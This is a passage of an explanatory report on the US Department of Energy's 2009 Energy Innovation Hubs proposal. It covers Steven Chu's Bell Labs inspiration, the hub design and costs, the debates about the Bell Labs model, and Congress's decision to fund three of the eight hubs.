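# The DOE Energy Innovation Hubs: the Bell Labs Model, the 2009 Fight in Congress, and Lessons for a Public AI Safety Centre

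## What did Steven Chu propose in 2009?

The Energy Innovation Hubs are research centres that the US Department of Energy (DOE) began to set up in 2010. Each hub takes on one problem the department has chosen, such as making fuel directly from sunlight. Its work runs from basic science through to engineering, and it receives about $25 million a year for five years. Steven Chu, a physicist who became US Energy Secretary in January 2009, proposed the hubs that spring. He had spent nine years at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the AT&T telephone monopoly, and called the hubs "Bell Lablets". He wanted each hub's scientists to work largely under one roof.

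Chu asked Congress for $280 million to start eight hubs. Congress funded three at $22 million each, a total of $66 million, according to Physics Today's *Congress rejects most of Chu’s energy ‘Bell Lab-lets’* (2009). The centres DOE later built were consortia, in which several institutions share one award under a lead institution and most staff stay at their own institutions. Anyone proposing a public AI safety centre, a government-funded institution that would do or coordinate research on making advanced AI safe, would also have to decide where the researchers would work and who would control the money, and persuade a legislature to provide it.

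### The department Chu took over

Most of the Department of Energy's (DOE's) money does not go to energy. Its *FY 2010 Congressional Budget Request* (2009) totalled $26.4 billion, about 60 per cent of which was for the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons ($9.9 billion) and the clean-up of old weapons sites ($5.8 billion). DOE funds energy research from the rest, and divides that research between the Office of Science and a group of applied offices.

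The Office of Science, which requested $4.9 billion for 2010, pays for basic research in physics, chemistry, biology and computing. It supports investigators at more than 300 academic institutions and provides large machines, such as accelerators, x-ray sources and supercomputers, that some 24,000 visiting researchers expected to use that year. The applied offices each cover a group of related technologies: Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy ($2.3 billion), Fossil Energy ($882 million), Nuclear Energy ($845 million), and Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability ($208 million). DOE calls each of these divisions a program office, and each has its own line in the budget.

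DOE also has its national laboratories, which are large permanent research sites such as Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley. Xconomy's *Energy Secretary Steven Chu* reported that Chu had 30,000 government scientists and engineers under him. His complaint was not about a lack of laboratories.

### The gap between science and usable technology

Chu came to the department from one of those laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley, which he had directed from 2004 to the end of 2008. He had been a researcher at Bell Labs from 1978 to 1987 and then a professor at Stanford. In *Steven Chu*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls arriving at Bell Labs as one of about two dozen young scientists and becoming head of the Quantum Electronics Research Department in 1983. He remembered life at the company as "practically perfect in every way". His group there showed how to cool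 atoms with laser light and then trap them, work for which he shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Four weeks into his new job, Chu told reporters that basic research was one of the best things DOE did. Janet Raloff's *Science News* article, *DOE wants to become more like Bell Labs*, reports that he also conceded the department would win no superlatives for helping to turn that research into commercial products. He told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources much the same on 5 March, describing a "gulf" between the science that DOE supports and its development into things "that look like they might fly" (*Proposals on Energy Research and Development*, 2009).

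Cost is part of the problem. Chu told the senators that each step from basic research towards a pilot plant multiplies the cost, sometimes by five and sometimes by ten. Testing an unusual idea in a laboratory is cheap, but a commercial-scale plant can cost billions, and private investors will not put up that money until they have been shown that they are unlikely to lose it. *DOE FY 2010 Budget Request and Recovery Act Funding for Energy Research* (Anadon, Gallagher and Bunn, 2009), an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the common term "valley of death" for this stretch between invention and deployment.

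The other part is organisational, and Chu had some direct influence over it. If one office pays for discovery and another for application, a promising result can go unused because nobody in the second office is responsible for picking it up. The Department of Energy's *Basic Energy Sciences*, a chapter of the 2010 request, rejects the "traditional linear model" of science first and technology second as too slow for the energy problem. Chu told the Senate committee that he was designing a structure in which his under secretaries would have to share a significant amount of money and agree on how to spend it.

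Jeff Bingaman, who chaired the committee, was also trying to close the gap. He had put a "Grand Challenges" programme into a draft bill after seeing a combustion laboratory in California piece together money from the Office of Science, an applied office and industry. Chu replied that the two of them were almost perfectly aligned, but that he thought it best if the plan came from the department, and he asked for some flexibility.

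Later in March, Chu (2009), in a *Statement of Steven Chu* to the House science committee, called for car batteries with two to three times the energy density that could survive 15 years of deep discharges, solar power five times cheaper than the technology of the day, and design tools that would cut the energy use of buildings by up to 80 per cent. He added that these were not hard goals. He also wanted DOE to do for energy what his old employer, the telephone company's laboratory, had done for communications, and to become "the modern version of the old Bell Labs". Two months after the statement, all three subjects returned as topics for hubs, and the Bell Labs comparison returned with them. In April he put the comparison more bluntly at a conference in Washington, as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Chu* (2009): "Is there a Bell Labs in renewables today? Well, no."

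### Eight topics in five offices

DOE presented its detailed budget request on 7 May 2009. At that day's briefing, Chu said the hubs would attract the best people and let them be nimble in pursuing research problems, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *FY 2010 Department of Energy Office of Science Request* (2009). In his slides for the briefing, *FY 2010 Budget*, DOE's chief financial officer, Steve Isakowitz, matched each of the eight hubs to the program office that would pay for it.

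| Topic, May 2009 | Office that would pay | What the hub would work on |
|---|---|---|
| Fuels from Sunlight | Science | Making fuel directly from sunlight, without plants or microbes |
| Batteries and Energy Storage | Science | Better ways of storing electrical energy |
| Solar Electricity | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | New concepts and materials for turning sunlight into electricity |
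| Energy Efficient Building Systems Design | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | Combining materials, designs and control systems so that buildings use less energy |
| Extreme Materials | Nuclear Energy | How materials behave under radiation, heat and corrosion over long periods |
| Modeling and Simulation | Nuclear Energy | Computer tools for designing reactors and fuel cycles |
| Carbon Capture and Storage | Fossil Energy | Cheaper ways of separating carbon dioxide from other gases |
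| Grid Materials, Devices and Systems | Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability | Materials that let the electricity grid adapt to changing conditions |

DOE changed the list slightly in a nine-page paper on the hubs issued on 22 July, which AIP's *Administration Highlights Proposed DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) quotes at length. The paper lists "nuclear fuel management" in place of Extreme Materials. This change may be smaller than it looks, since DOE had said in May that the materials hub would support the development of new fuels and waste forms. The July paper also states that the modelling hub was for nuclear reactors, which the May title had left unclear. The other six topics are the same apart from minor wording changes.

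Chu's diagnosis led him to propose spreading the hubs over five offices. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review (*DOE Energy Hubs on the Brink*, 2009) that Chu wanted eight hubs, dispersed across the laboratories' research, "to transform the culture and practices of the lab system". If Muro was right, the number was part of the plan, because a single hub might solve its own problem but would do little to change how the rest of the department worked.

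The arrangement also meant there was no single fund for the hubs. The offices for science, renewables and nuclear energy each asked for $70 million for two hubs, and the offices for fossil energy and electricity would each fund one hub at $35 million. The burden was very uneven. Two hubs made up 1.4 per cent of the Office of Science's request, but the one grid hub made up about a sixth of the electricity office's. The nuclear office had to fund its two hubs while its total request fell by $26 million from the year before. Because each hub was in a different part of the budget, Congress could accept one and reject another.

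The May request gave little detail beyond the hubs' titles. In its chapter, the Office of Science justified the battery hub and the sunlight hub with nearly identical paragraphs. The July paper was much more detailed, but by then House appropriators had already complained that DOE had not explained its plans.

### How a hub was to work

DOE, and in the end Chu himself, would choose the problem. This was unusual for research that included basic science, where an agency more often announces a broad field and lets scientists propose what to study. In the July paper, DOE described the eight topics as the most critical barriers to national energy and climate goals, and the hardest to solve with the usual ways of organising research. Teams would compete for each topic. A national laboratory, university, company or non-profit could lead a team, and outside scientists would review the proposals.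 DOE wanted teams to include economists and policy specialists where they were useful, and each hub was to have a plan for intellectual property so that its inventions could reach the market.

Scientists would run each hub and have more power than the holder of an ordinary grant. DOE expected them to follow the whole laboratory's work from day to day and gave them, on paper, the authority to move people and money quickly, whether to start a new effort around a recent result or to drop work that was going badly. MIT Technology Review noted that they would be on site "rather than behind a desk in Washington". The idea came from Chu's experience of Bell Labs, as did the wish to have the researchers close together, although DOE's statements about location were less consistent than the rest of the design.

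An award would last five years. Chu argued that the long term would help recruitment as much as planning, because good scientists would be more willing to join, and to try something daring, if they did not have to justify themselves every year. DOE's plans for renewal are less clear, because its language shifted. In May, Chu (2009) warned Senate appropriators in his *Statement of Steven Chu* that renewal would not be automatic and would require "exceptional scientific progress". By July, DOE was writing that it would renew for a second five years any hub that met its very high standards. It now required exceptional progress only for a third term, which it expected to grant extremely rarely. A chart in the same July paper mentions only the "possibility" of a renewal. DOE probably had one likely renewal in mind, and so a life of about ten years for a hub that did well.

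Each hub would get $10 million in its first year for renovation, equipment and instruments, but the July paper expressly excluded new "bricks and mortar" construction. DOE's later *What are the Energy Innovation Hubs?* (2010) also allowed hubs to lease a building. Avoiding construction kept the start-up cost down, but it meant that a hub would need a host with spare space, which in practice pointed to an existing laboratory or university.

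Chu told the Senate appropriators that a hub should develop a technology until the risk was low enough for industry to take it over. The Harvard analysts thought that the hubs, "if designed properly", could strengthen the link between basic and applied research and break down barriers between disciplines.

### What the hubs would cost

The sums are simple, but the request itself covers only the first year, so it is worth following them further. One hub would receive $25 million a year, plus the $10 million for starting up:

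- First year of one hub: 25 + 10 = $35 million
- Five years of one hub: 35 + (4 × 25) = $135 million
- First year of eight hubs: 8 × 35 = $280 million
- Five years of eight hubs: 8 × 135 = $1,080 million
- Ten years of eight hubs: 1,080 + (8 × 5 × 25) = $2,080 million

Chu asked for $280 million in 2009, and DOE capped a single award at $135 million. The last figure assumes that DOE would renew every hub once, at the same yearly rate and with no second start-up payment. House appropriators made the same calculation in a committee report that AIP's *Uncertain Outlook for DOE’s Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) reprints, and put the possible total at more than $2 billion over ten years.

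The $280 million was about 1 per cent of DOE's request for the year. It was also tiny compared with the $38.7 billion the department had just received from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus law of February 2009. But the stimulus money came once, whereas the eight hubs would need $200 million in every year after the first. The scale would also have been new to the scientists involved. MIT Technology Review put a typical university research project at $150,000 a year, so one hub would have had the income of more than 160 such projects.

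### The hubs beside DOE's other new programmes

The hubs were the last of four programmes that DOE started or proposed within about two years to speed up energy research.

The Bioenergy Research Centers came first, in 2007. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the University of Wisconsin and Lawrence Berkeley each led one of the three centers, which worked on fuels from plants. In April 2009 DOE launched the Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs), smaller groups doing basic science, mostly at universities. That month it also launched the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which is modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and gives short-term grants to risky technology projects.

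| Programme | Size | Purpose | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Innovation Hubs | Eight proposed, at $25 million a year each plus $10 million to start | Carry one technology from basic research through engineering to a hand-off to industry | Five years, with one renewal likely |
| Energy Frontier Research Centers | 46 centres, at $2 to $5 million a year each | Basic science that removes known obstacles to new energy technology | Five years |
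| ARPA-E | Grants of $0.5 to $10 million per project | Early technologies that are too risky for industry to fund | One to three years |
| Bioenergy Research Centers | Three centres, at $25 million a year each | Basic and applied research on biofuels | Running since 2007 |

An EFRC brought together roughly 12 to 20 senior investigators, and a hub would have had as much money as about five to twelve EFRCs. DOE officials stressed that a hub had to produce new materials, components or working systems as well as knowledge, while an EFRC only had to produce knowledge and publish it for others to use. DOE would judge a request for renewal partly on the hub's effect on technology. Scientists had proposed their own subjects for the EFRCs from a long list of energy questions, but DOE would name the problem for each hub in its call for proposals.

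Like the hubs, ARPA-E aimed for practical results, but its managers were federal employees who oversaw many small projects. Chu told the Senate in March that if a project did not look promising after two or three years, "one pulls the plug and moves on". In a hub, a scientist working in the same laboratory as the researchers would make that decision, so several competing approaches to one problem could be continued or dropped without anyone having to write a new proposal.

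The hubs most closely resembled DOE's Bioenergy Research Centers, which had the same yearly budget and the same mixture of basic and applied work. Chu told Congress in May that he had modelled the hubs on them. He was running Lawrence Berkeley when DOE picked it to lead one of the centres. But the centres were limited evidence for the hubs, because they were under two years old when Chu sent in his request. He could point to yeasts that produced fuels resembling gasoline and to better ways of getting sugars out of grasses, but these were laboratory results, and no centre had yet handed a technology to industry in the way he expected the hubs to.

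Chu presented the new programmes as complementary, each covering its own part of the range from basic to applied science. On paper they are fairly distinct, but they are harder to tell apart by subject, because a hub, an EFRC and an ARPA-E grant could all support battery research, for instance. House appropriators had this overlap in mind when they called the hubs redundant.

### How a request becomes money

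A US agency cannot spend money on its Secretary's plan until Congress provides the funds, even if the President has approved the plan. The President sends Congress a budget request for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Congress may then pass an authorization, a law that sets up or permits a programme and often specifies a sum for it. The money itself comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress passes each year. Bingaman complained at the March hearing that the requested, authorized and appropriated sums tended to differ, and said he would like to get them "in sync". Chu welcomed the sums in Bingaman's draft authorization but answered that everything depended on what the appropriators would provide.

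DOE's appropriators are the House and Senate subcommittees on energy and water development. Each drafts a spending bill, which the full appropriations committee sends on with a report explaining its decisions and giving the agency instructions. Each chamber then votes on its own version. Negotiators from both chambers settle the differences in a conference, both chambers vote again, and the President signs the bill. A programme can lose its money at any of these stages, or get some of it back. That is why DOE was still publishing material about the hubs in late July, after both committees had cut them.

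DOE could promise a hub $135 million over five years, but Congress would decide on the money one year at a time, and the July paper made even the first awards contingent on the final 2010 budget. Chu offered his scientists freedom from short funding cycles in the sense that they would not have to reapply to DOE every year, though DOE would still have to go back to Congress.

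## What did Chu take from Bell Labs, and could it be copied?

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and its customers paid for most of Bell Laboratories' work through their phone bills, so the laboratory didn't have to ask a legislature for that money. The arrangement lasted from 1925, when AT&T set up the laboratory, until a court settlement broke up the telephone system in 1984.

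### A laboratory paid for by phone bills

Shortly after AT&T's breakup, the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, described the old system in *Information Technology R&D* (1985). AT&T had owned 22 local telephone companies, a long-distance division called Long Lines, and a manufacturer, Western Electric. Bell Labs designed the equipment that Western Electric made, helped to plan the network, and did research. It had about 15,000 staff in the late 1960s and 25,000 in the early 1980s, when its budget had reached $2 billion a year, according to Jon Gertner's *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026).

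| Who paid in 1982 | Share of the budget | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 54% | Designing and developing particular products |
| Western Electric | 3% | Products for government contracts |
| Local telephone companies | 11% | Computer information systems |
| AT&T | 32% | Research and systems engineering |

AT&T raised most of its 32 per cent through a "license contract" with the local companies. It charged them up to 2.5 per cent of their yearly revenue for central services and put about 30 per cent of the proceeds into research, along with a contribution from Long Lines. Research therefore took at most about three-quarters of a cent from each dollar of the local companies' revenue (0.025 × 0.30 = 0.0075). The companies had little say in how AT&T spent the money, and they could not withdraw. State regulators had approved the charge, according to the National Research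 Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). The report describes it as a tax on service revenues that more than covered almost six decades of "unfettered investigations".

Research was a small part of what Bell Labs did. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that it took about 10 per cent of the laboratory's resources, defining research as work from which the company expected no specific short-term benefit. The National Research Council, using figures collected by A. Michael Noll, counts about 1,200 researchers in 1981, or roughly one employee in twenty. The proportion was much the same in the late 1990s, when MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* reported 1,300 researchers in a workforce of 24,000. Nearly everyone else designed and developed things for the telephone system.

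A hub's $25 million a year was tiny compared with the budget of Bell Labs as a whole, but less so compared with that of its research side. US consumer prices slightly more than doubled between the early 1980s and 2009, so the laboratory's $2 billion was worth about $4.4 billion by the time of Chu's request. One hub's budget would have equalled about 0.6 per cent of that, and all eight together less than 5 per cent. The research side alone had about $440 million in 2009 money, so one hub would have equalled nearly 6 per cent of it and all eight about 45 per cent. At Bell Labs' spending per researcher, $25 million would have supported about 70 researchers, and fewer if the hub also had to pay for engineering. These rough sums suggest that "lablet" was a fair name for a hub, and that all eight together would have been a serious research organisation.

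### What Chu remembered

Chu spent his nine years at Bell Labs on the research side, and he mostly praised features of that side. In a 2009 talk at MIT, reported by MIT Technology Review, he recalled how fast Bell Labs decided whether to fund a new idea. A manager talked to the researchers who had thought of it, and could say no within an hour or yes "within a day or a week". Managers could decide this fast because they were scientists who could judge a proposal themselves, and because they already had the money. A grant agency usually has neither advantage, since it sends proposals to outside reviewers and spends on a yearly schedule. In his note for the Nobel Foundation, Chu complained that the growing work of obtaining funds at Stanford had "stolen much of my precious thinking time".

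Chu also valued having experts close by. He told the MIT audience that one or two conversations were usually enough to lead a researcher to "a world expert", who could explain what others had tried and what to avoid. In the Nobel note he partly credits the cramped laboratories and cubicles, which forced the young scientists to follow one another's progress. Gertner credits nearly the opposite layout. Mervin Kelly, later the laboratory's president, spread the departments of the Murray Hill campus apart so that people would have to walk and would meet on the way. Chu and Gertner may both be right about the conversations, but their accounts don't show how much the buildings contributed to them.

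Chu also valued the range of work at Bell Labs, which did basic science, applied science and engineering in one organisation. According to Xconomy, he told staff at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that universities seldom manage this kind of collaboration because they keep researchers in departments, which he called "stovepipes". Eric Isaacs, who had spent 15 years at Bell Labs before becoming director of Argonne National Laboratory, similarly told Physics Today that Bell had "the full value chain". Isaacs had an interest in the matter because he wanted Argonne to host the battery hub.

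The Nobel note also complicates the picture of quick and wise managers with two stories of work they discouraged or stopped. Chu's department head told him to spend his first six months in the library and talking to people before he chose a subject. He chose positronium, an atom made of an electron and its antiparticle that destroys itself in about 140 billionths of a second. Other scientists had already published 12 failed attempts at the measurement he wanted. After two years without results, his managers "strongly suggested" that he give up. He carried on with a colleague, Allen Mills, and they found their signal with only about four atoms per laser pulse. Management had also stopped Arthur Ashkin's work on trapping atoms with light, about four years before Chu began talking to him informally. Those conversations led Chu to the laser cooling experiments that won him the Nobel Prize.

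In two important cases, managers misjudged the science, and the research survived because Bell Labs kept its researchers even when managers lost patience with their projects. Chu could ignore strong advice without losing his post, and Ashkin was still there to talk to years after the company had ended his experiment. DOE wanted hub leaders to be able to drop unpromising work quickly, as Bell Labs could, but a leader who used that power as intended might well have ended the positronium experiment in its second year.

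### Freedom and urgency

Chu and other admirers of Bell Labs told Physics Today that it stood out for letting scientists pursue basic research for years with no clear path to a product. Chu said the hubs would give top scientists the same flexibility to pursue their research in any direction.

DOE's own description of the hubs was much less relaxed. In its July 2009 paper, quoted by AIP, the department wrote that it wanted "a fierce sense of urgency to deliver solutions". Chu said much the same in August, when the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology met for the first time. "It's not about writing research papers anymore," he said, according to APS News' *Chu Lays Out Ambitious Plan for Energy Research*. "You've got to deliver the goods." He promised to keep funding astrophysics and other basic science, but thought that having something to focus the mind was "not so bad".

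The urgency came from DOE's other models, the laboratories of the Second World War. The July paper names Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, both part of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It also names "Lincoln Labs at MIT that developed radar", mistakenly, because MIT did its wartime radar work at the Radiation Laboratory and founded Lincoln Laboratory only in 1951. In August 2010 the Department of Energy credited radar to Lincoln Lab in one paragraph of a web page and to the Radiation Laboratory in another. The same page puts the invention of the transistor in the 1950s, although Bell Labs made the first one in December 1947. By February 2012, when the department asked for proposals for a battery hub, it had the radar history right, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub* (2012) names the MIT Radiation Laboratory alone. The errors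 suggest that DOE had not looked very closely at the laboratories it was citing, though the plan did not depend on these details.

DOE took its style of management for the hubs from the wartime laboratories. On the 2010 page, it wrote that the hubs copied the laboratories' "forceful centralized scientific management". It argued that radar, the transistor and the atomic bomb were developed quickly partly because outstanding scientists actively directed a team organised around one challenge. In the 2012 call for proposals, DOE asked for management that was "forceful and scientifically astute", and for scientist-managers who could make quick decisions. On a page archived in 2016, it had softened the phrase to "strong scientific management" and no longer mentioned radar.

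The transistor fits this account only in part, because William Shockley set the problem but nobody planned how it would be solved. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) describes how Shockley's group had tried and failed to build a semiconductor amplifier. In 1946 he asked a new recruit, John Bardeen, to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the electric field. The laboratory then encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study those electrons as basic physics, which they did for more than a year. In November 1947 they made a lucky discovery that led to the transistor.

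In Riordan's view, Kelly understood that scientists of this quality could not be told exactly what to study, so he gave them a general mission, improving communications, and let them decide how to pursue it. This is probably the best answer to the charge that Chu was asking for two incompatible things, because a laboratory can hold scientists to a purpose while letting them choose their methods. But the answer fits Bell Labs better than a hub. "Communications" was broad enough to include Claude Shannon's mathematics and, eventually, radio astronomy, while a hub had a single topic, such as fuels from sunlight, and five years to show progress on it.

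Another reason the wartime laboratories are a weaker guide is that their one customer, the military, badly wanted the product and would take it at almost any price. Chu's targets were largely about price. For example, he wanted solar power to cost a fifth of what it did, so a panel that worked well but cost too much would have been a failure. Bell Labs was much closer to this situation. Gertner writes that its managers counted something as an innovation only once it had made a service better or cheaper and the company was using it on a large scale.

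A hub's leaders would also have had more supervision than Bell's research managers. DOE staff and outside scientists would review the hub's progress periodically, and an oversight board set up by the Secretary would decide on renewal. Such supervision is normal for public money, but it would have given the hub's leaders Kelly's powers inside the laboratory but not his independence from its funders. Issues in Science and Technology's *Transforming Energy Innovation* describes managing outside intervention as "an integral part of the challenge" for energy research institutions.

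### Two objections from MIT

MIT Technology Review asked two people at MIT about Chu's idea in August 2009, and neither thought that a new Bell Labs was the right goal. Howard Anderson, a professor at the Sloan School of Management and a venture capitalist, said that many people had tried to build a small Bell Labs and that it had "never quite succeeded". He thought a hub would lose its best people because, unlike Bell Labs in its great days, it would have to compete with 125 venture capital firms. He said that if a scientist on a government salary made a breakthrough, investors like him would offer the scientist $5 million and a chance to get rich.

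One reply is that some of these departures would count as success. DOE wanted the hubs to transfer technology to industry, and a scientist who leaves to start a company based on a proven idea does that. The loss is serious only if people leave too early or if the team depends on the person who leaves.

Bell Labs also lost people, even without venture capitalists trying to hire them away. Riordan notes that Shockley, Bardeen, Charles Townes and Philip Anderson all eventually moved to universities, and Chu himself left for Stanford in 1987. The laboratory could withstand these losses because it kept recruiting. Chu told the scientists at Pacific Northwest that his group had been "hired young" and had grown up together. He said two-thirds of them later joined the National Academy of Sciences and five won Nobel Prizes. A hub that hired unknown people in their twenties and thirties would have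 been less exposed to Anderson's problem than one that hired stars.

The timing may also have helped Chu. Kelly hired Shockley and several other important scientists during the Great Depression, when he had money and most universities and companies did not. Conditions were somewhat similar in the spring of 2009. Inside Climate News reported that BP was cutting a quarter of its solar workforce and Shell was closing its solar and wind work. Investors were also reluctant to fund energy technology until someone else had shown that it worked. Anderson's warning therefore seems strongest for products that are cheap to develop, such as software for designing buildings, and weakest for materials inside a nuclear reactor.

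He was still right about one difference, job security. The Office of Technology Assessment lists it, along with stable funding, among the things that drew good scientists to Bell Labs, and a five-year award provides little of it. In Physics Today's *Let’s re-create Bell Labs*, the physicist Mark Raizen later proposed a private foundation that would bring in fellows for six years, most of them tenured professors. The professors could return to their university posts, so the laboratory would not have to promise them a career, but it would lose most of them when their fellowships ended.

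William Aulet, who directed the MIT Entrepreneurship Center, objected to the model itself. He thought industry had moved to a more open approach, citing Cisco, the network equipment company, which drew on many outside researchers and was willing to spin technology off into other firms. He liked the idea of clusters of researchers but expected an open network to do better than a laboratory that tried to do everything itself. Gertner later asked in his book whether anyone still needs an organisation like Bell Labs in an age of venture capital and open innovation. Venkatesh Narayanamurti, a Harvard scholar who had worked at Bell Labs, repeated the question in a review of the book, cited in *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?* (Corneliussen, 2013).

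Brookings (2009) had already proposed a public version of Aulet's network in February, calling for a national network of regional "energy discovery-innovation institutes" run by universities, national laboratories or partnerships of the two. *2009 Brookings e-DII Key Points* (2009), a set of notes on the proposal, suggests placing the institutes off campus and outside the laboratories' fences, to free them from the habits of universities and laboratories.

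Bell Labs was less closed than Aulet implies. Its scientists published about 2,000 papers a year, and university researchers often spent a summer or a sabbatical there. The government also obliged AT&T to license its patents. The semiconductor industry grew out of the transistor licences, and the National Research Council regards it as perhaps the most notable benefit of the whole research programme. Open networks often depend on basic research that others have paid for. CableLabs, a research consortium of American cable television companies, helped its members build fibre-optic networks. It did no fundamental research and drew on earlier work from places such as Bell Labs.

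The history of the internet supports Aulet's case, however. The Pentagon's research agency funded the internet's forerunner, the Arpanet, and spread the work over many institutions. Managers at Bell Labs did not see its value. A single organisation can be wrong about an entire field, and a network of them has more chances to be right. Aulet was encouraged by the July paper because it gave the hubs closer ties to industry. His objection was really to the Bell Labs name and to a self-sufficient laboratory, which DOE was not planning.

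### Why did Bell Labs work?

Writers who want another Bell Labs disagree about why the first one succeeded. Some put freedom first. 1517's *Why Bell Labs Worked*, from a venture fund's newsletter, traces the laboratory's style to Alexander Graham Bell, who suggested research to his associates, funded it and then left them largely alone. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) discusses an essay by Brian Potter, who points out that researchers could spend a few years on something that interested them, with only light pressure to choose subjects useful to the company. But Potter does not think freedom was enough. According to the summary in The Browser's *Recreating Feet*, he concludes that discoveries from the Second World War and a vertically integrated monopoly fuelled the laboratory, and that the conditions in which it thrived no longer exist.

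Gertner, who wrote the best-known history of Bell Labs, *The Idea Factory*, has shifted his emphasis over time. A Physics World review quotes his conclusion that a rich exchange of ideas matters far more than competition in producing new insights. In his 2026 article he still credits the mixture of disciplines, Kelly and luck, but he locates the "ultimate secret" in the laboratory's place within AT&T, where research could pass into Western Electric's factories and from there into the telephone network. His example is Morris Tanenbaum, who made a working silicon transistor at Bell Labs one evening in March 1955 and wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make". Tanenbaum was already thinking about production because he worked for a company that would manufacture the transistor.

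The two conclusions are compatible because one is about having ideas and the other is about getting them used. Ownership did not make it easy to get ideas used, however. Riordan describes how Kelly had to station Bell Labs engineers inside some Western Electric plants, such as the one in Allentown, Pennsylvania, to get research into production. Fairchild Semiconductor had similar trouble. When two of its leaders left to found Intel, they chose not to have a separate research laboratory and put research and development into the production units.

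The breakup of 1984 is a partial test of these explanations, because it took away Bell Labs' guaranteed income and captive customers but not its link to manufacturing. AT&T gave up the local telephone companies, and with them the licence contract, but kept both Bell Labs and Western Electric. The link to manufacturing also survived AT&T's second split in the mid-1990s, when most of Bell Labs went with the factories to a new company, Lucent.

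Research at Bell Labs survived the breakup of AT&T, but the kind of work changed. *Research at Bell* (1984), from the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy, reports that Arno Penzias, the Nobel laureate who ran the laboratory's research, promised an audience in April 1984 that the depth and breadth of the work would survive. The number of researchers in the old Bell companies rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, before falling to 1,570 in 2001. Penzias already noted that the pace had quickened and that new discoveries might appear as patents before they appeared in journals. By the late 1990s, about half of the laboratory's researchers were working with business units on joint projects with milestones and timetables, and scores of veterans had resigned. Riordan writes that research that would not make money within several years had become hard to justify.

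This pattern suggests that monopoly money mainly allowed researchers to work on long-term problems. The factories remained after the 1984 breakup, as did most of the managers and scientists at first, but research gradually became more short-term. This is only one case, and other large companies were cutting back their central laboratories in the same period, so the breakup cannot explain everything. Still, the case counts against the view that researchers' freedom depended only on enlightened management, because managers who wanted to preserve that freedom could not afford to.

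The monopoly also had drawbacks that admirers tend to leave out. AT&T long prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment to their lines, and it adopted some of Bell Labs' inventions slowly or not at all. Engineers there first described a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but began testing one in Chicago only in the late 1970s, partly because regulators delayed it. A company without competitors can let its scientists work on a problem for decades, but it can also be slow to use what they find. Chu wanted to give scientists that much time and still put their results to use quickly.

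### What a five-year award could reproduce

DOE could copy Bell Labs' management fairly easily, even without a monopoly. A hub's director could be a working scientist with a budget and the authority to approve work within a week. The hub could put chemists next to engineers, buy them good equipment with the $10 million in start-up money, and spare them from writing grant proposals. DOE would have to choose good directors and leave them alone between reviews, which is possible for a government department but harder than it sounds.

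Five years would also have been long enough for some of the research Bell Labs did in its six decades. Chu's positronium experiment, which had produced no results after two years, would still have fitted within one term, as would the work on surface electrons that led to the transistor. The cellular telephone would have taken too long, even with a renewal. A hub could therefore support a risky experiment, or several in a row, but it could not promise to stay with a technology until the world was ready to use it.

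The surrounding organisation is harder to copy. Small groups made many of Bell Labs' discoveries, but they could call on thousands of specialists in the same company. A hub of about 70 researchers cannot match that range of expertise, though it could get some of it from a host institution. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Chu asked his audience what could be "the new Bell Labs", had 4,300 staff and an annual budget of $881 million. A hub at a laboratory of that size would have been more like a department of Bell Labs than a small version of the whole, which was perhaps the most realistic way to apply the idea.

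A hub award could not reproduce the security of Bell Labs' funding. The local telephone companies could not withdraw from the licence contract that helped fund Bell Labs, whereas all funding under the 2012 call for battery proposals depended on what Congress appropriated. A small charge on electricity bills would have been closer to the Bell arrangement, but Chu was asking for ordinary appropriations.

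DOE had no Western Electric either. It did not make batteries or solar panels, or run a power network that would have to buy them. It relied instead on industrial partners and a plan for intellectual property, and Chu knew that companies' demand for new technology could be weak. He told the President's advisers that Wall Street punished American companies for research that took four or five years, and that Sony had commercialised the lithium-ion battery, which he described as an American invention. A hub might develop a technology until a company could safely take it up, but it had no parent company to do so.

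## Why did Congress pay for only three of the eight hubs?

Congress paid for the three hubs that Senate appropriators had been willing to accept. House appropriators had offered money for one hub, on any of the eight topics, and wanted to see how it did before considering more. Senate appropriators considered each hub separately, backed one, and agreed to two more if DOE could free up the money. The House committee explained its caution at length but the Senate committee explained very little, so it is easier to say why Congress cut the request than why it chose these three hubs.

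### From the request to the law

Chu defended the request at hearings in May and June 2009. The Senate Appropriations Committee issued its report, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2010* (2009), on 9 July, and the House Appropriations Committee issued a report with the same title (2009) four days later. The House passed its bill on 17 July and the Senate passed a different version on 29 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2010).

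DOE and the White House responded between those two votes. DOE published its paper on the hubs on 22 July, 76 days after the budget request, and the White House objected to the cuts on 27 July. By then both committees had written their reports and the House had voted, so the administration's best remaining chance to reverse the cuts was the conference.

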